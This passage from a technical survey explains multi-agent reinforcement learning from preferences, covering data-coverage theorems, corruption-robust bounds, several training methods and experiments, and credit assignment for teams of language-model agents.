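With one agent, a pessimistic learner only needs data that cover the best policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that with several agents, data covering only the equilibrium are not enough. Their proof uses two small games. In each, one player chooses up or down and wants the number in the payoff table to be high, while the other chooses left or right and wants it to be low.

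| Joint action | Game 1 | Game 2 | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up, left | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Up, right | 1 | 0 | No |
| Down, left | 0 | 1 | No |
| Down, right | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

In game 1 the equilibrium is up and left. The number would fall to 0 if the first player switched to down and rise to 1 if the second switched to right, so neither wants to change. In game 2 the equilibrium is down and right, for the same reasons. The data include both equilibria but show only that the two are equally good, which is true in both games, so the learner can't tell which game it is in.

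The problem remains if the players randomise. If they choose up with probability $p$ and left with probability $q$, the Nash gap is $(2-p-q)/2$ in game 1 and $(p+q)/2$ in game 2. The two gaps add up to 1, so any policy has a gap of at least 0.5 in one of the games, however many comparisons the learner collects.

A single agent can deal with an untested action by avoiding it. In a game, the learner also has to know whether another agent would gain from one. For example, records of two shops that always charged the same price would show that both owners like high prices, but not that undercutting pays 15.

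Zhang and colleagues prove that unilateral coverage is enough. This means that the data cover the equilibrium and also every joint policy that differs from it in one agent's policy. For each candidate joint policy, their method combines an optimistic estimate $\overline V$ of what each agent could earn by deviating with a pessimistic estimate $\underline V$ of what it earns now. It then picks the policy with the smallest estimated gap:

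$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_i\Big[\overline V_i^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}-\underline V_i^{\pi}\Big]$$

With high probability, the true gap of any policy is no larger than its estimated gap. Unilateral coverage makes the estimated gap small for the equilibrium. The chosen policy's estimated gap is no larger than the equilibrium's, so its true gap is also small. The proof assumes that rewards and the environment's behaviour are linear in known features.

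Unilateral coverage requires far less than covering every combination of the agents' actions. Suppose each agent has five actions, there is only one situation, and each agent always takes the same action in equilibrium. With ten agents, the data must include the equilibrium and four alternatives for each agent, or $1+10\times 4=41$ joint actions, out of $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$.

| Agents | Joint actions for unilateral coverage | All joint actions |
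|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 25 |
| 5 | 21 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 41 | 9,765,625 |

This is the most favourable case. If every agent sometimes takes each of its five actions in equilibrium, unilateral coverage requires data on every joint action. In longer tasks, one agent's deviation can lead all the agents into new situations, which the data must also cover.

Collecting just the 41 joint actions would also be difficult in practice, because the developer would have to know the equilibrium in advance. Recordings of a well-coordinated team may contain many examples of the equilibrium but hardly any of the 40 deviations, so someone would have to make individual agents deviate on purpose.

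### Corrupted preferences

The results so far assume that nobody has tampered with the labels. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who can read the whole data set and change a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it at will, including both the recorded behaviour and the labels. Their algorithms first fit each agent's reward in a way that limits the influence of corrupted comparisons, then look for a joint policy with a small estimated gap.

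With $n$ agents and $m$ comparisons, and leaving out constants, logarithms and some other factors, the Nash gap is at most

$$n\,\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}+\frac{n}{\sqrt m}\ \text{ (uniform coverage)},\qquad n\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\frac{n}{\sqrt m}\ \text{ (unilateral coverage)}$$

Uniform coverage means that the data represent every joint policy well. The exponent $1-o(1)$ is only slightly below 1 when $\varepsilon$ is small, so halving the corruption roughly halves its effect. Under unilateral coverage, the effect scales with $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so halving it requires cutting the corruption to a quarter. If an attacker changes 1% of the data, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 but $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.1. More data shrink only the $n/\sqrt m$ term, so they do not reduce the effect of corruption if the corrupted share stays the same.

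The factor $n$ is less worrying than it looks, because the Nash gap is a sum over $n$ agents. The square-root rate is the same as earlier researchers found for one agent, so adding agents doesn't make the dependence on corruption worse. These bounds describe how errors shrink, but they would be little help in deciding how much corruption a real system can tolerate, because the full bound for uniform coverage contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. For ten steps, that factor is at least $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

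Nika and colleagues leave open whether any method could beat the square-root rate under unilateral coverage. Their proofs apply to linear rewards, not to neural networks in general, and they have not yet tested the algorithms in experiments.

### A weaker equilibrium that is easier to compute

The algorithms for finding Nash equilibria are also impractical, because they estimate the gap of every possible joint policy. Ten agents with five actions in each of two situations have $25^{10}$, or about 95 trillion, joint policies, even counting only those without randomness. A better search method might help, but probably not in every game. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) point out in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for games with a single step. This makes it one of the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of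 problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method for finding it.

Nika and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker target, the coarse correlated equilibrium. Agents randomise independently in a Nash equilibrium, but here a coordinator may draw the joint action at random and tell each agent its part. No agent can gain by committing to a different policy before it hears its instruction.

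Two robots meet at a narrow doorway. If one goes and the other waits, the first earns 2 and the second earns 1. If both wait they earn nothing, and if both go they crash and lose 10 each. If a coordinator tosses a coin to decide which robot goes, each earns 1.5 on average. If the other followed the coordinator, a robot that always went would average −4 and one that always waited would average 0.5, so both do better by following the coordinator. If the robots randomise independently, the only equilibrium in which both use the same rule has each going with probability 2/13 and earning about 0.15 on average.

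With this target and unilateral coverage, Nika and colleagues' algorithm keeps the square-root rate and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. It works backwards from the last step, and at each step the agents repeatedly adjust their policies until none would have done much better by always taking the same action.

To coordinate when in use, agents need a shared source of randomness, which agents from competing companies may not have. Yorulmaz and colleagues study learners that do not share policies, rewards or random numbers. They prove that no polynomial-time algorithm lets such learners reach accurate coarse correlated equilibria in long-running games, assuming that problems like computing Nash equilibria take nearly exponential time. Nika and colleagues avoid this obstacle by computing the joint policy centrally, for tasks of fixed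 length.

Low prices are still the only equilibrium of the one-day pricing game under the weaker target, coarse correlated equilibrium. A low price earns more whatever the rival does, so each agent would rather commit to it than follow a coordinator who sometimes tells it to charge more.

### One teacher for each agent

In the work described so far, agents may have conflicting interests. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, present MAGPIE, a method for teams with a common goal. Each agent has its own teacher, a person or a program that compares runs and judges how well that agent contributed. Nobody has to evaluate the whole team at once, and the agents can have different jobs.

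Their main theorem concerns an idealised procedure that takes each agent in turn, tries alternative policies while the others stay fixed, and keeps any change that the agent's teacher prefers. It stops when no teacher prefers any further change. Mu and colleagues assume that a teacher prefers a change if and only if it raises the team's average return. Every accepted change then improves the team's return, so with finitely many policies the procedure must eventually stop. At that point, no agent can raise the team's return by changing its policy alone, which is what Mu and colleagues mean by a Nash equilibrium.

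The theorem depends largely on the assumption that a teacher's approval matches the team's return exactly. Given that, the procedure moves towards higher returns and uses the teachers to measure them. The assumption is demanding because a teacher compares individual runs, while its approval has to match the average over all runs, lucky and unlucky. Mu and colleagues themselves call the theorem's assumptions idealised and impractical.

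In the pricing game, with each owner as teacher and the summed reward as the team's return, the assumption fails at once:

| Change | Deciding owner's reward | Summed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A lowers its price | Rises from 10 to 15 | Falls from 20 to 17 |
| Agent B lowers its price | Rises from 2 to 5 | Falls from 17 to 10 |

Each owner approves the change to their own agent, and each change makes the team worse off. The procedure stops with both agents charging low prices. This is an equilibrium between the owners, but not in Mu and colleagues' sense, because either agent could raise the sum from 10 to 17 by returning to a high price.

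MAGPIE is meant for cooperative tasks, so it doesn't cover competing shops. But the same problem can arise within a team. One of Mu and colleagues' test tasks is a phone production line with three stages, where each agent sets the speed of its own stage. If the first agent's teacher judges mostly by output, it may approve a speed that overloads the second stage. The teacher could consider the whole line, but then it would have to do the difficult evaluation that separate teachers were supposed to make unnecessary.

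In practice, MAGPIE learns a reward for each agent and trains the team on the sum of these rewards. Mu and colleagues prove that a joint policy that maximises this sum is an equilibrium for the team, provided that when an approved change helps one agent and harms the others, the total harm is smaller than the gain. Undercutting breaks this condition too, since A gains 5 and B loses 8.

MAGPIE encourages the condition by adding a penalty to reward learning whenever a teacher prefers a run with a lower estimated sum. This pushes the learned rewards to fit the condition, whether or not it is true. A's owner prefers undercutting to high prices and B's owner prefers the reverse, so one of the two preferences incurs the penalty unless the estimated sums are equal.

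Two more theorems deal with errors in the learned rewards. With unlimited comparisons that cover everything relevant, each agent's learned reward approaches the true one, apart from its scale and an added constant. If every learned reward is within $\varepsilon_r$ of the truth, an agent can raise the true team return by at most

$$\frac{2n\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

by changing alone. With three agents, an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 6. If each agent's reward lies between 0 and 1, the team's return can be as high as 300, so this is a fairly strong guarantee.

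However, it assumes that all the learned rewards have the same scale. Suppose a change raises one agent's reward by 1 and lowers another's by 0.6, so the sum rises by 0.4. If the second agent's learned reward is twice as large as it should be, the estimated sum falls by 0.2, and training rejects a change that would help the team. Comparisons from a teacher that never makes mistakes can't determine the scale, because they reveal only a ranking, as in the single-agent theory.

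Even when every assumption holds, the step-by-step procedure can stop at a poor result. Suppose two robots carry a table and must leave by the same door. The left door earns the team 10, the right door earns 5, and choosing different doors earns nothing. If both start with the right door, a switch by either robot alone would reduce the return to zero, so both teachers reject the change and the team never tries the left door.

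### Whether to aim for an equilibrium

When different people own the agents, it makes sense to aim for an equilibrium, because an owner who could gain by retraining their agent probably will, and other arrangements are therefore unlikely to last. This reason mostly disappears when one developer controls all the agents. The developer can train the table-carrying robots to maximise the team's return, and neither robot has an owner who would want it to do anything else.

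A small Nash gap doesn't mean that the outcome is good for people. In the pricing game, the outcome with the largest gap is the best for the owners and, with the figures above, the worst for the buyers. The gap also ignores changes that several agents make together, such as both shops agreeing to raise their prices or both robots agreeing to use the left door. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a long reference work on games and reinforcement learning, Garrido-Merchán (2026) considers Nash equilibrium an inadequate target for learning when agents' interests are neither identical nor directly opposed.

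Training may also fail to reach an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán discusses proofs that no general learning rule can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium if each agent's updates ignore the others' rewards. Independent learners that do reach an equilibrium may settle on the safe one instead of the best one. Suppose two agents each get a reward of 10 if both choose an ambitious plan, but an agent that chooses it alone gets nothing. A safe plan always gives 7. Both agents choosing the ambitious plan is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the safe plan. If each agent thinks the other is equally likely to choose either, the ambitious plan gives 5 on average and the safe plan 7. Learners whose choices are noisy tend to end up with the safe plan, although both would do better with the ambitious one.

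A designer therefore has to choose among equilibria as well as find one, for example by picking the one with the highest total reward. This choice again raises the questions of whose rewards to count and how to put them on the same scale.

### New agents and unfamiliar partners

A policy from an equilibrium is good only if the other agents play their part in the same equilibrium. At the narrow doorway, it is an equilibrium for one robot to go and the other to wait, whichever robot goes. Suppose two manufacturers each train a pair of robots, and each then sells the robot that learned to go. Each robot worked perfectly with its training partner, but the two crash when they meet. A cautious manufacturer could train its robots always to wait, which guarantees a reward of at least zero. But if both manufacturers do that, neither robot gets through the door.

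Developers often treat other agents as part of the environment so they can use ordinary single-agent methods. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct when the other agents' policies are fixed but wrong when those agents are also learning. A partner that its owner updates every month falls between these two cases. After such an update, the reward model may still describe the user's wishes correctly, but the policy trained on it may have become a poor response to the new partner.

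The theorems on multi-agent RLHF also assume a fixed number of agents. If an eleventh agent with five actions joins the ten in the earlier example, unilateral coverage requires 45 joint actions instead of 41. All 45 include an action by the newcomer, so the old comparisons, which were collected without it, cover none of them unless the developer can assume that the newcomer doesn't affect the others' rewards. Theorists have yet to show what data would be enough when agents keep joining and leaving, or when the partners come from companies that don't share their data.

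The standard theory also handles human partners badly. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) notes that the usual framework assumes agents maximise their expected reward, and extends it to people who follow prospect theory, a psychological model in which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. An agent trained to expect a perfectly rational partner could misjudge, for instance, how large a possible gain would persuade a person to risk a loss.

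## Simulated experiments with preference-trained teams

Researchers have mostly tested multi-agent RLHF in small simulated worlds, where teams of up to 20 agents cover landmarks, cook meals or fight battles. Each world has a built-in score, so researchers can check how well a team trained on preferences performs. These experiments test only part of the theory, because the agents that learn together nearly always share a goal.

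### Which runs to compare

The researchers who proved that unilateral coverage is enough also tested how much the choice of data matters in practice. They trained expert teams on the true score, kept half-trained "rookie" versions, and recorded runs by four kinds of team:

- all experts;
- experts with one rookie, which supply the unilateral data;
- all rookies;
- agents that act at random.

As in the theory, each pair of runs had one label per agent, but here a program supplied the labels. The researchers trained the team on the sum of the learned rewards, with two additions.

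The first addition smooths the reward over time. A label covers a whole run, so the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the run's total reward. A reward of 1 at each of ten steps fits the labels exactly as well as a reward of 10 at the last step, but agents learn more easily from the first. The reward model may also pick up irrelevant habits. Expert teams often open with the same moves, for instance, and the model can learn to recognise them by those moves instead of by their good play. The researchers therefore penalised jumps between neighbouring steps:

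$$\text{loss}=\text{Bradley–Terry loss}+\frac{\alpha}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\sum_h (r_{h+1}-r_h)^2$$

In the example, the sum is 0 for the even reward and 100 for the reward that comes all at once.

The second addition is a penalty for leaving the data, a practical form of pessimism. An imitation model $\pi_b$ estimates how often the recorded teams took each joint action $a$ in situation $s$, and the team's reward at each step becomes

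$$\sum_i r_i+\beta\log\pi_b(a\mid s)$$

The researchers capped the penalty at 10. In Overcooked, they used a penalty strength of $\beta=10$, so every joint action with an estimated probability below 37% receives the full penalty.

The table shows average returns for three tasks. In Spread, agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents has to reach a landmark that only the other agent knows. In Overcooked, two cooks work in a shared kitchen.

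| Recorded runs | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of all four kinds | −21.2 | −18.9 | 238.9 |
| Half expert, a quarter with one rookie, a quarter random | −21.0 | −18.8 | 221.8 |
| Three-quarters expert, a quarter random | −21.0 | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| Expert only | −21.0 | −29.0 | 3.4 |

The Overcooked results fit the theory well. Replacing the one-rookie runs with more expert runs cut the return from about 222 to 35, although the return varied a lot between repetitions. A second learning algorithm gave almost the same pattern. In Reference, however, random runs were as useful as one-rookie runs, and only the expert-only data failed. Comparing runs that are about equally good reveals little about what makes a run good, and the reward model in Reference did fail to give informative rewards. In Spread, the choice of data hardly mattered.

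Tag was an exception. Predators in this task chase a prey and need to move precisely, so the share of expert runs mattered more than variety. Their return was about 29 with the most varied data and about 36 with some of the mixes that had more expert runs.

The penalty for leaving the data was essential in some tasks. In Overcooked, the team scored 0 without it, about 150 at $\beta=1$ and 239 at $\beta=10$. A penalty this strong pushes the team towards whatever the recorded teams did most often, so part of its success may come from imitation. But imitation can't explain all of it, because the team trained only on expert runs had the same penalty and scored 3. Smoothing helped in Spread and Reference but not in Tag or Overcooked.

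### Learning without a separate reward model

In *O-MAPL*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) trained cooperative teams directly on comparisons, much as direct preference optimisation trains language models. They argue that learning the reward and the policy in separate stages takes a lot of data and that a mismatch between the stages can make the policy worse.

Their method learns a function $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward the team can expect after taking joint action $a$ in situation $s$. If $V(s')$ is the value of the next situation, the reward for the current step must be

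$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

For example, if $Q$ is 10, the next situation is also worth 10 and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the implied reward is $10 - 0.9 \times 10 = 1$. Putting the expression for the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula makes it possible to train $Q$ directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

A team has too many joint actions to learn a separate value for each, so O-MAPL gives every agent its own value function and combines them in a sum with learned weights. Each agent then imitates its recorded actions, especially those that led to better results for the team than expected. After training, each agent can act using only its own observations.

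Bui and colleagues tested the method on 19 battles in the video game StarCraft II, with 2,000 pairs of recorded runs per battle. They labelled the pairs in two ways. One was a rule that preferred whichever run came from the better set of recordings, such as "expert" over "medium". The other was to give GPT-4o a description of each run, including the units' health and positions, and ask which was better. These are the average win rates over the 19 battles:

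| Method | Labels from the rule | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| O-MAPL | 35% | 38% |
| Similar method with equal weights for all agents | 32% | 36% |
| Separate reward model, then policy training | 24% | 30% |
| Imitating the preferred runs | 26% | 30% |
| Each agent learning from the comparisons independently | 23% | 27% |

With labels from the rule, O-MAPL had the highest win rate in 16 battles and tied for the highest in another. The learned weights added only about three points on average, so most of its lead over the method with a separate reward model had other causes. That method did no better on average than imitating the preferred runs, though it might have with more data or a different training algorithm.

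GPT-4o's labels worked better than the rule's for every method, possibly because GPT-4o had information about what happened in each run. The rule ranks runs only by the set they came from, so it places a bad run from a good set above a good run from a bad one.

O-MAPL also had the highest average return on three simulated robot tasks, with 1,000 pairs each. Its lead was large on one (1,114 against 890 for the separate reward model) and only 2% on the other two.

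### Comments from people

A person who watches a team fail may be able to explain what went wrong, but a comparison can't record that explanation. *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used such explanations to train three cooks in another version of Overcooked. Unlike the other methods here, M3HF starts from a known task reward, which gives 200 points for delivering the right salad and 10 for chopping a vegetable. The team has trouble learning from this reward because it must complete a long series of steps before earning the 200 points.

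Training pauses up to five times. At each pause:

1. A person watches a video of the team and comments in ordinary language.
2. GPT-4o works out which agent each comment is for and turns it into a reward by filling in a template. If the person says that the red cook should fetch the onion, that cook loses reward in proportion to its distance from the onion.
3. The new reward joins the agent's existing ones, and older comments gradually lose weight.
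4. After more training, the new reward gains weight if the team's score on the original task has improved, and loses weight otherwise.

Wang and colleagues tested M3HF in three kitchens with two recipes. It did better than three standard training methods in all six combinations, each repeated three times. They examined the method's parts in a divided kitchen, where the cooks have to pass each other ingredients for a three-vegetable salad.

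| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 102.7 |
| Without adjusting weights for performance | 68.7 |
| Without sorting the comments first | 45.3 |
| With comments only at the start | 43.1 |

Repeated comments probably helped because people could respond to the team's latest mistakes. In another comparison on the same task, Wang and colleagues report that the full method scored 164.8 after 400 rounds of training, while the best of three hand-written bonus rewards reached 94.9 after 1,000 rounds. They don't explain why their method's score differs so much between the two comparisons, or say how many people gave feedback.

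The M3HF experiments also included simulated poor feedback, which falsely claimed the team had succeeded and had nothing to improve. The team then did only slightly worse than with ordinary training. M3HF can limit the damage because it checks every comment against the original score, but most tasks that need reward modelling have no such score. The false praise was also fairly harmless because it recommended no changes, whereas a plausible but bad plan could do more damage before the weights change.

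Gemini 1.5 Pro's comments on the same videos were less useful than human comments. Its advice was vague, such as to coordinate better, and brought little benefit. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better. With human comments, M3HF also beat the standard methods on most measures in simulated five-a-side football, including the share of matches won.

### One evaluator for each agent

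Mu and colleagues tested MAGPIE, which gives each agent its own evaluator, on three landmark tasks and a simulated phone factory. They compared it with a team trained by the same learning algorithm on the hand-built task reward. MAGPIE collected new comparisons throughout training, in batches of 300 pairs per agent, to keep the reward models current as the team's behaviour changed.

MAGPIE performed nearly as well as the hand-built reward on all four tasks. In Spread, it learned slightly more slowly and reached slightly lower final performance, but it stayed close to the hand-built reward with teams of three to six agents. Training took at most about 1% longer.

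In the factory, phones arrive at random and pass through component mounting, assembly and testing. The agent at each stage chooses a low, medium or high speed, and higher speeds use more energy. The team's reward increases by 0.5 for each finished phone and decreases by 1 for each unit of queue overflow and by 0.02 for each unit of energy.

The evaluators were simple programs, not people. The first agent's evaluator used the output of its own stage and of the whole line, overflow at its own stage and the next, and energy use. The hand-built reward used nearly the same measures, so somebody still had to specify what each agent should achieve. The experiment shows that comparisons can convey such a specification well enough to train a team, but it didn't test whether a person could judge one agent's contribution as reliably as these programs did.

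The theorems about MAGPIE depend on evaluators whose approval matches the team's interests. Mu and colleagues designed their programs to account for the whole team, and the penalty meant to enforce this match made little difference to the final results. These tests therefore don't show what happens when an evaluator favors its own agent too much.

MAGPIE also outperformed two methods that use one label for the whole team, but the comparison put those methods at a disadvantage. Whenever the evaluators disagreed about a pair, Mu and colleagues gave the whole-team methods a random label, to imitate an overwhelmed human judge. If three evaluators' preferences were independent, all three would agree on a quarter of the pairs, and three-quarters would get random labels. Evaluators with a common goal should agree more often. A fairer test would have a judge compare the team's overall results, or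 measure how often people make mistakes when they judge a whole team.

### What to ask a judge

Suppose a judge watches recordings of two shifts at the phone factory. In the second shift, the queue at the assembly stage overflows.

The judge could say which shift went better overall, which is the kind of label O-MAPL uses. The judge then gives only one answer per pair of shifts and doesn't have to know who caused the overflow. But the judge has to weigh everything the team did, which gets harder as teams grow and roles vary more. The learning algorithm also has to infer from the overall verdict which agent should change, and that may take many more comparisons.

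Another option is to compare teammates within one shift, for example by asking whether the assembly agent contributed more than the testing agent. Mu and colleagues report that a method called DPM uses such comparisons, but object that they make sense only if the agents do similar jobs. A judge can compare two forklift drivers by the number of pallets they moved, but has no obvious common measure for assembly and testing. Comparing every pair in a team of ten also takes 45 answers.

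With MAGPIE, an expert instead judges whether the assembly agent did better in the first shift or the second. Different experts can judge different agents, and a team of ten agents needs ten judgments per pair of recordings. But each expert has to separate the agent's contribution from its circumstances. For example, if the assembly queue overflowed because the first agent worked too fast, an expert who watches only the assembly agent could wrongly mark it down.

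The coverage experiments also collected one label per agent, but these labels reflected how much reward an agent received, not how much it contributed to the team. The two can differ when agents have different owners, as in the pricing game.

### Simulated judges and shared goals

Bui and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that no human-labelled preference datasets existed for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues used human feedback that year, but collected it as comments rather than comparisons. Mu and colleagues still used simulated evaluators in 2026.

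The amount of labelling is one obstacle to using people. The coverage experiments used 384,000 pairs of runs for each of the three landmark and chasing tasks. At four seconds per answer, about the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, labelling them would take more than 400 hours per task for each agent. A judge who has to follow several agents at once would probably need longer. The 2,000 pairs per StarCraft battle are far more practical, but Bui and colleagues still list the amount of data as a limitation of their method, especially if people have to supply it.

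Simulated judges also avoid many of the problems human judges caused in the single-agent experiments. The labels in the coverage experiments follow the Bradley–Terry formula by design, so those experiments can't test what happens when people's errors don't fit it. MAGPIE's evaluators apply the same rule every time and never rate a team as competent because it looks confident. GPT-4o can make mistakes that a simple rule wouldn't, but Bui and colleagues judged the resulting teams by whether they won, so those mistakes could not inflate the results.

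The tests also provide little evidence about conflict. In tag, only the predators learned, while the prey followed a fixed, pretrained policy. The football team likewise played against a built-in opponent. Bui and colleagues say that tasks mixing cooperation and competition would need different methods. The coverage theorems apply to agents with conflicting interests, but the experiments measured the team's return, not the Nash gap. To test the theory directly, researchers could train agents for owners with different interests, such as the two shops, and then retrain one agent at a time to see how much its owner would gain.

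## Training teams of language models

Products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can divide a job among several language-model agents. One might plan, another write code and a third review it. Developers can write instructions for each role and leave the models unchanged, or train the models together so that the planner learns to write plans that that specific coder can use.

The usual training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or a variant of it. The team makes a group of attempts at the same task, and a check scores each final result. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four attempts succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58. Training then makes the agents more likely to write what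 they wrote in the successful attempt and less likely to write what they wrote in the others.

### Why a shared reward teaches slowly

The simplest method gives every agent the team's reward. When the team succeeds, an agent that did nothing or gave bad advice that the others ignored receives the same reward as the agent that solved the problem.

On average, a shared reward still pushes each agent in the right direction. Suppose a planner's notes make no difference and the team succeeds half the time. Training will strengthen some notes and weaken others by chance, but these changes cancel out over enough attempts. Larger teams need more attempts, however. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) calculate in *COSAC* that the variance of a shared signal grows in proportion to the number of agents, because each agent's reward also depends on the other agents' luck. By that rule, a team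 of ten needs five times as many attempts as a team of two to get an equally reliable signal.

Training can also fail to correct a harmful agent. It compares the agent's messages only with one another, so if they are all about equally harmful, the reward gives no signal that the team would do better without them.

### Credit with and without one agent

One remedy is to compare the team's result with what it would have achieved without the agent. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply this to a pair of models that solve maths problems. A Thinker writes out some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. In their method, CCPO, the Solver also answers each problem without the Thinker's help. The Thinker's credit is

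$$\Delta=R_{\text{team}}-R_{\text{Solver alone}}$$

Here is a made-up example with 100 problems, in which a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0.

| Team's answer | Solver's answer alone | Problems | Shared reward for the Thinker | Thinker's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 52 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | 0 | −1 |
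| Average | | | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The shared reward averages 0.70, although the Thinker raises the success rate only from 60% to 70%. The reward is also the same for the 8 problems that were solved only without the Thinker as for the 22 that were not solved with or without it.

The same subtraction doesn't work for the Solver, because without the Solver there is no answer. Li and colleagues instead reward the Solver for a mixture of the team's result and the result it gets alone, giving the team's result more weight if the Thinker has helped in the past.

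The experiments compared CCPO against a shared reward, using pairs of models trained on 7,500 problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 problems similar to those used in training, and on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems.

| Model in both roles | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
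| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

CCPO did better on MATH500 every time, but by at most 11 problems out of 500. With a different training algorithm and another model, Olmo 3, it did worse than the shared reward (84.4% against 87.0%). Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation because of the extra solo answers.

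Theory also gives reason to expect only small gains. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo result leaves the average update unchanged and can reduce the noise in updates. But their proof compares CCPO with a raw shared reward, while GRPO already subtracts the group's average. Suppose all four attempts at a problem succeed, and the solo answers paired with them are right, wrong, right and wrong. GRPO then makes no update because all the rewards are equal. CCPO assigns credits of 0, 1, 0 and 1, so it strengthens the second and fourth pieces of reasoning, although nothing suggests that they were better. If the Thinker's reasoning instead turns four correct solo answers into wrong ones, every credit is −1, and subtracting the average leaves no signal to correct the Thinker.

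### Replacing one message

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object that removing an agent measures the value of having that agent, whereas training requires a measure of which of its messages were good. Their method, C3, takes the branching that can measure a single agent's steps and applies it to teams. An agent writes alternatives to one of its messages, the rest of the team finishes the task from each, and each message gets credit for how much better the team does with it than with the others. As with a single agent, each restart must restore the same state exactly, which is easy when the agents read only recorded text.

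Chen and colleagues trained a two-agent maths team based on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. They allowed every method eight final answers per problem and repeated the training five times. C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for a shared reward and 69.3% for a method that trains a separate network to predict each decision's value. On easier school maths, C3 and the shared reward tied at 93.4%. These tests limited answers to 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and one trained model per method, C3 improved on the untrained model by 2.26 points across four tests, compared with 1.17 for the value-predicting method.

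### Credit in longer sequences

C3 needs a separate reward for each alternative, which takes a lot of time or effort if the reward comes from a slow test or a person. COSAC, Deshmukh and colleagues' method, estimates credit from rewards the team has already received. It is meant for teams whose agents act in a fixed order, each seeing what the earlier ones wrote.

COSAC first sorts each agent's outputs into a few types, such as the answers A to D to a multiple-choice question. It then fits a simple model in which the team's reward is a sum of contributions $\hat\varphi_k(a_k)$, one for the type of output $a_k$ that each agent $k$ produced. An agent's credit has two parts:

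$$\hat\varphi_k(a_k)-\mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_k]\;+\;\sum_{j>k}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_j\mid a_k]-\mathbb{E}[\hat\varphi_j]\Big)$$

All the averages take the earlier agents' outputs as given. The first part compares the agent's contribution with its usual one, and the second measures its influence on later agents. Suppose a planner's choice is worth 0.1 more than its average choice and also raises the chance that the coder uses a sound approach from 60% to 80%. If a sound approach is worth 0.5 more than an unsound one, the planner's credit is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. COSAC estimates the influence on later agents by having them write new continuations, which it doesn't need to score.

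In one training run, four agents answered a question about which material spreads out to fill a larger container. The correct answer was A, air. The agents chose A, D, D and A, and the team received a reward of 0.5. Shared-reward training gave all four agents the same advantage, −0.016. COSAC gave them advantages of 0.040, −0.109, −0.109 and 0.138, which reinforced the two correct answers and discouraged the two wrong ones.

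In this example, Deshmukh and colleagues trained four agents, each a very small model (0.6 billion parameters), on ten science questions, one question at a time. They chose questions on which the agents initially disagreed, and varied how much the reward depended on the agents agreeing on the correct answer. The table shows the average final reward.

| What the team was rewarded for | Shared reward | C3 | COSAC |
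|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the correct answer | 0.838 | 0.650 | 0.910 |
| Half agreement, half individual correctness | 0.897 | 0.806 | 0.925 |
| Individual correctness | 0.922 | 0.625 | 0.903 |

The lead of 0.910 over 0.838 is weak evidence because each figure has a standard error of about 0.04. The scores also come from the questions used in training, so they don't show whether the teams got better at answering new ones. C3 did poorly partly because it used most of its reward budget on alternatives, which left it two full attempts per round when the others had eight.

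Deshmukh and colleagues also trained a planner, a coder, a reviewer and a finaliser on ten short programming tasks. Each agent had 1.7 billion parameters, and the reward was the share of tests that the final program passed. Averaged over all of training, COSAC scored 0.948 and the shared-reward method scored 0.867. But 81% of this difference came from one task, converting degrees to radians, and the two methods ended with the same reward in 22 of 30 paired runs.

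Adding up agents' separate contributions can fail when the value of one agent's choice depends on another's. In a test game, two agents each picked one of four numbers, and the reward depended on whether both numbers were odd or both even. Agents trained with the basic version of COSAC learned more slowly than agents trained on a shared reward. Adding a term for every pair of choices sped up learning, but the number of terms grows quickly with team size.

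### A lead agent and its helpers

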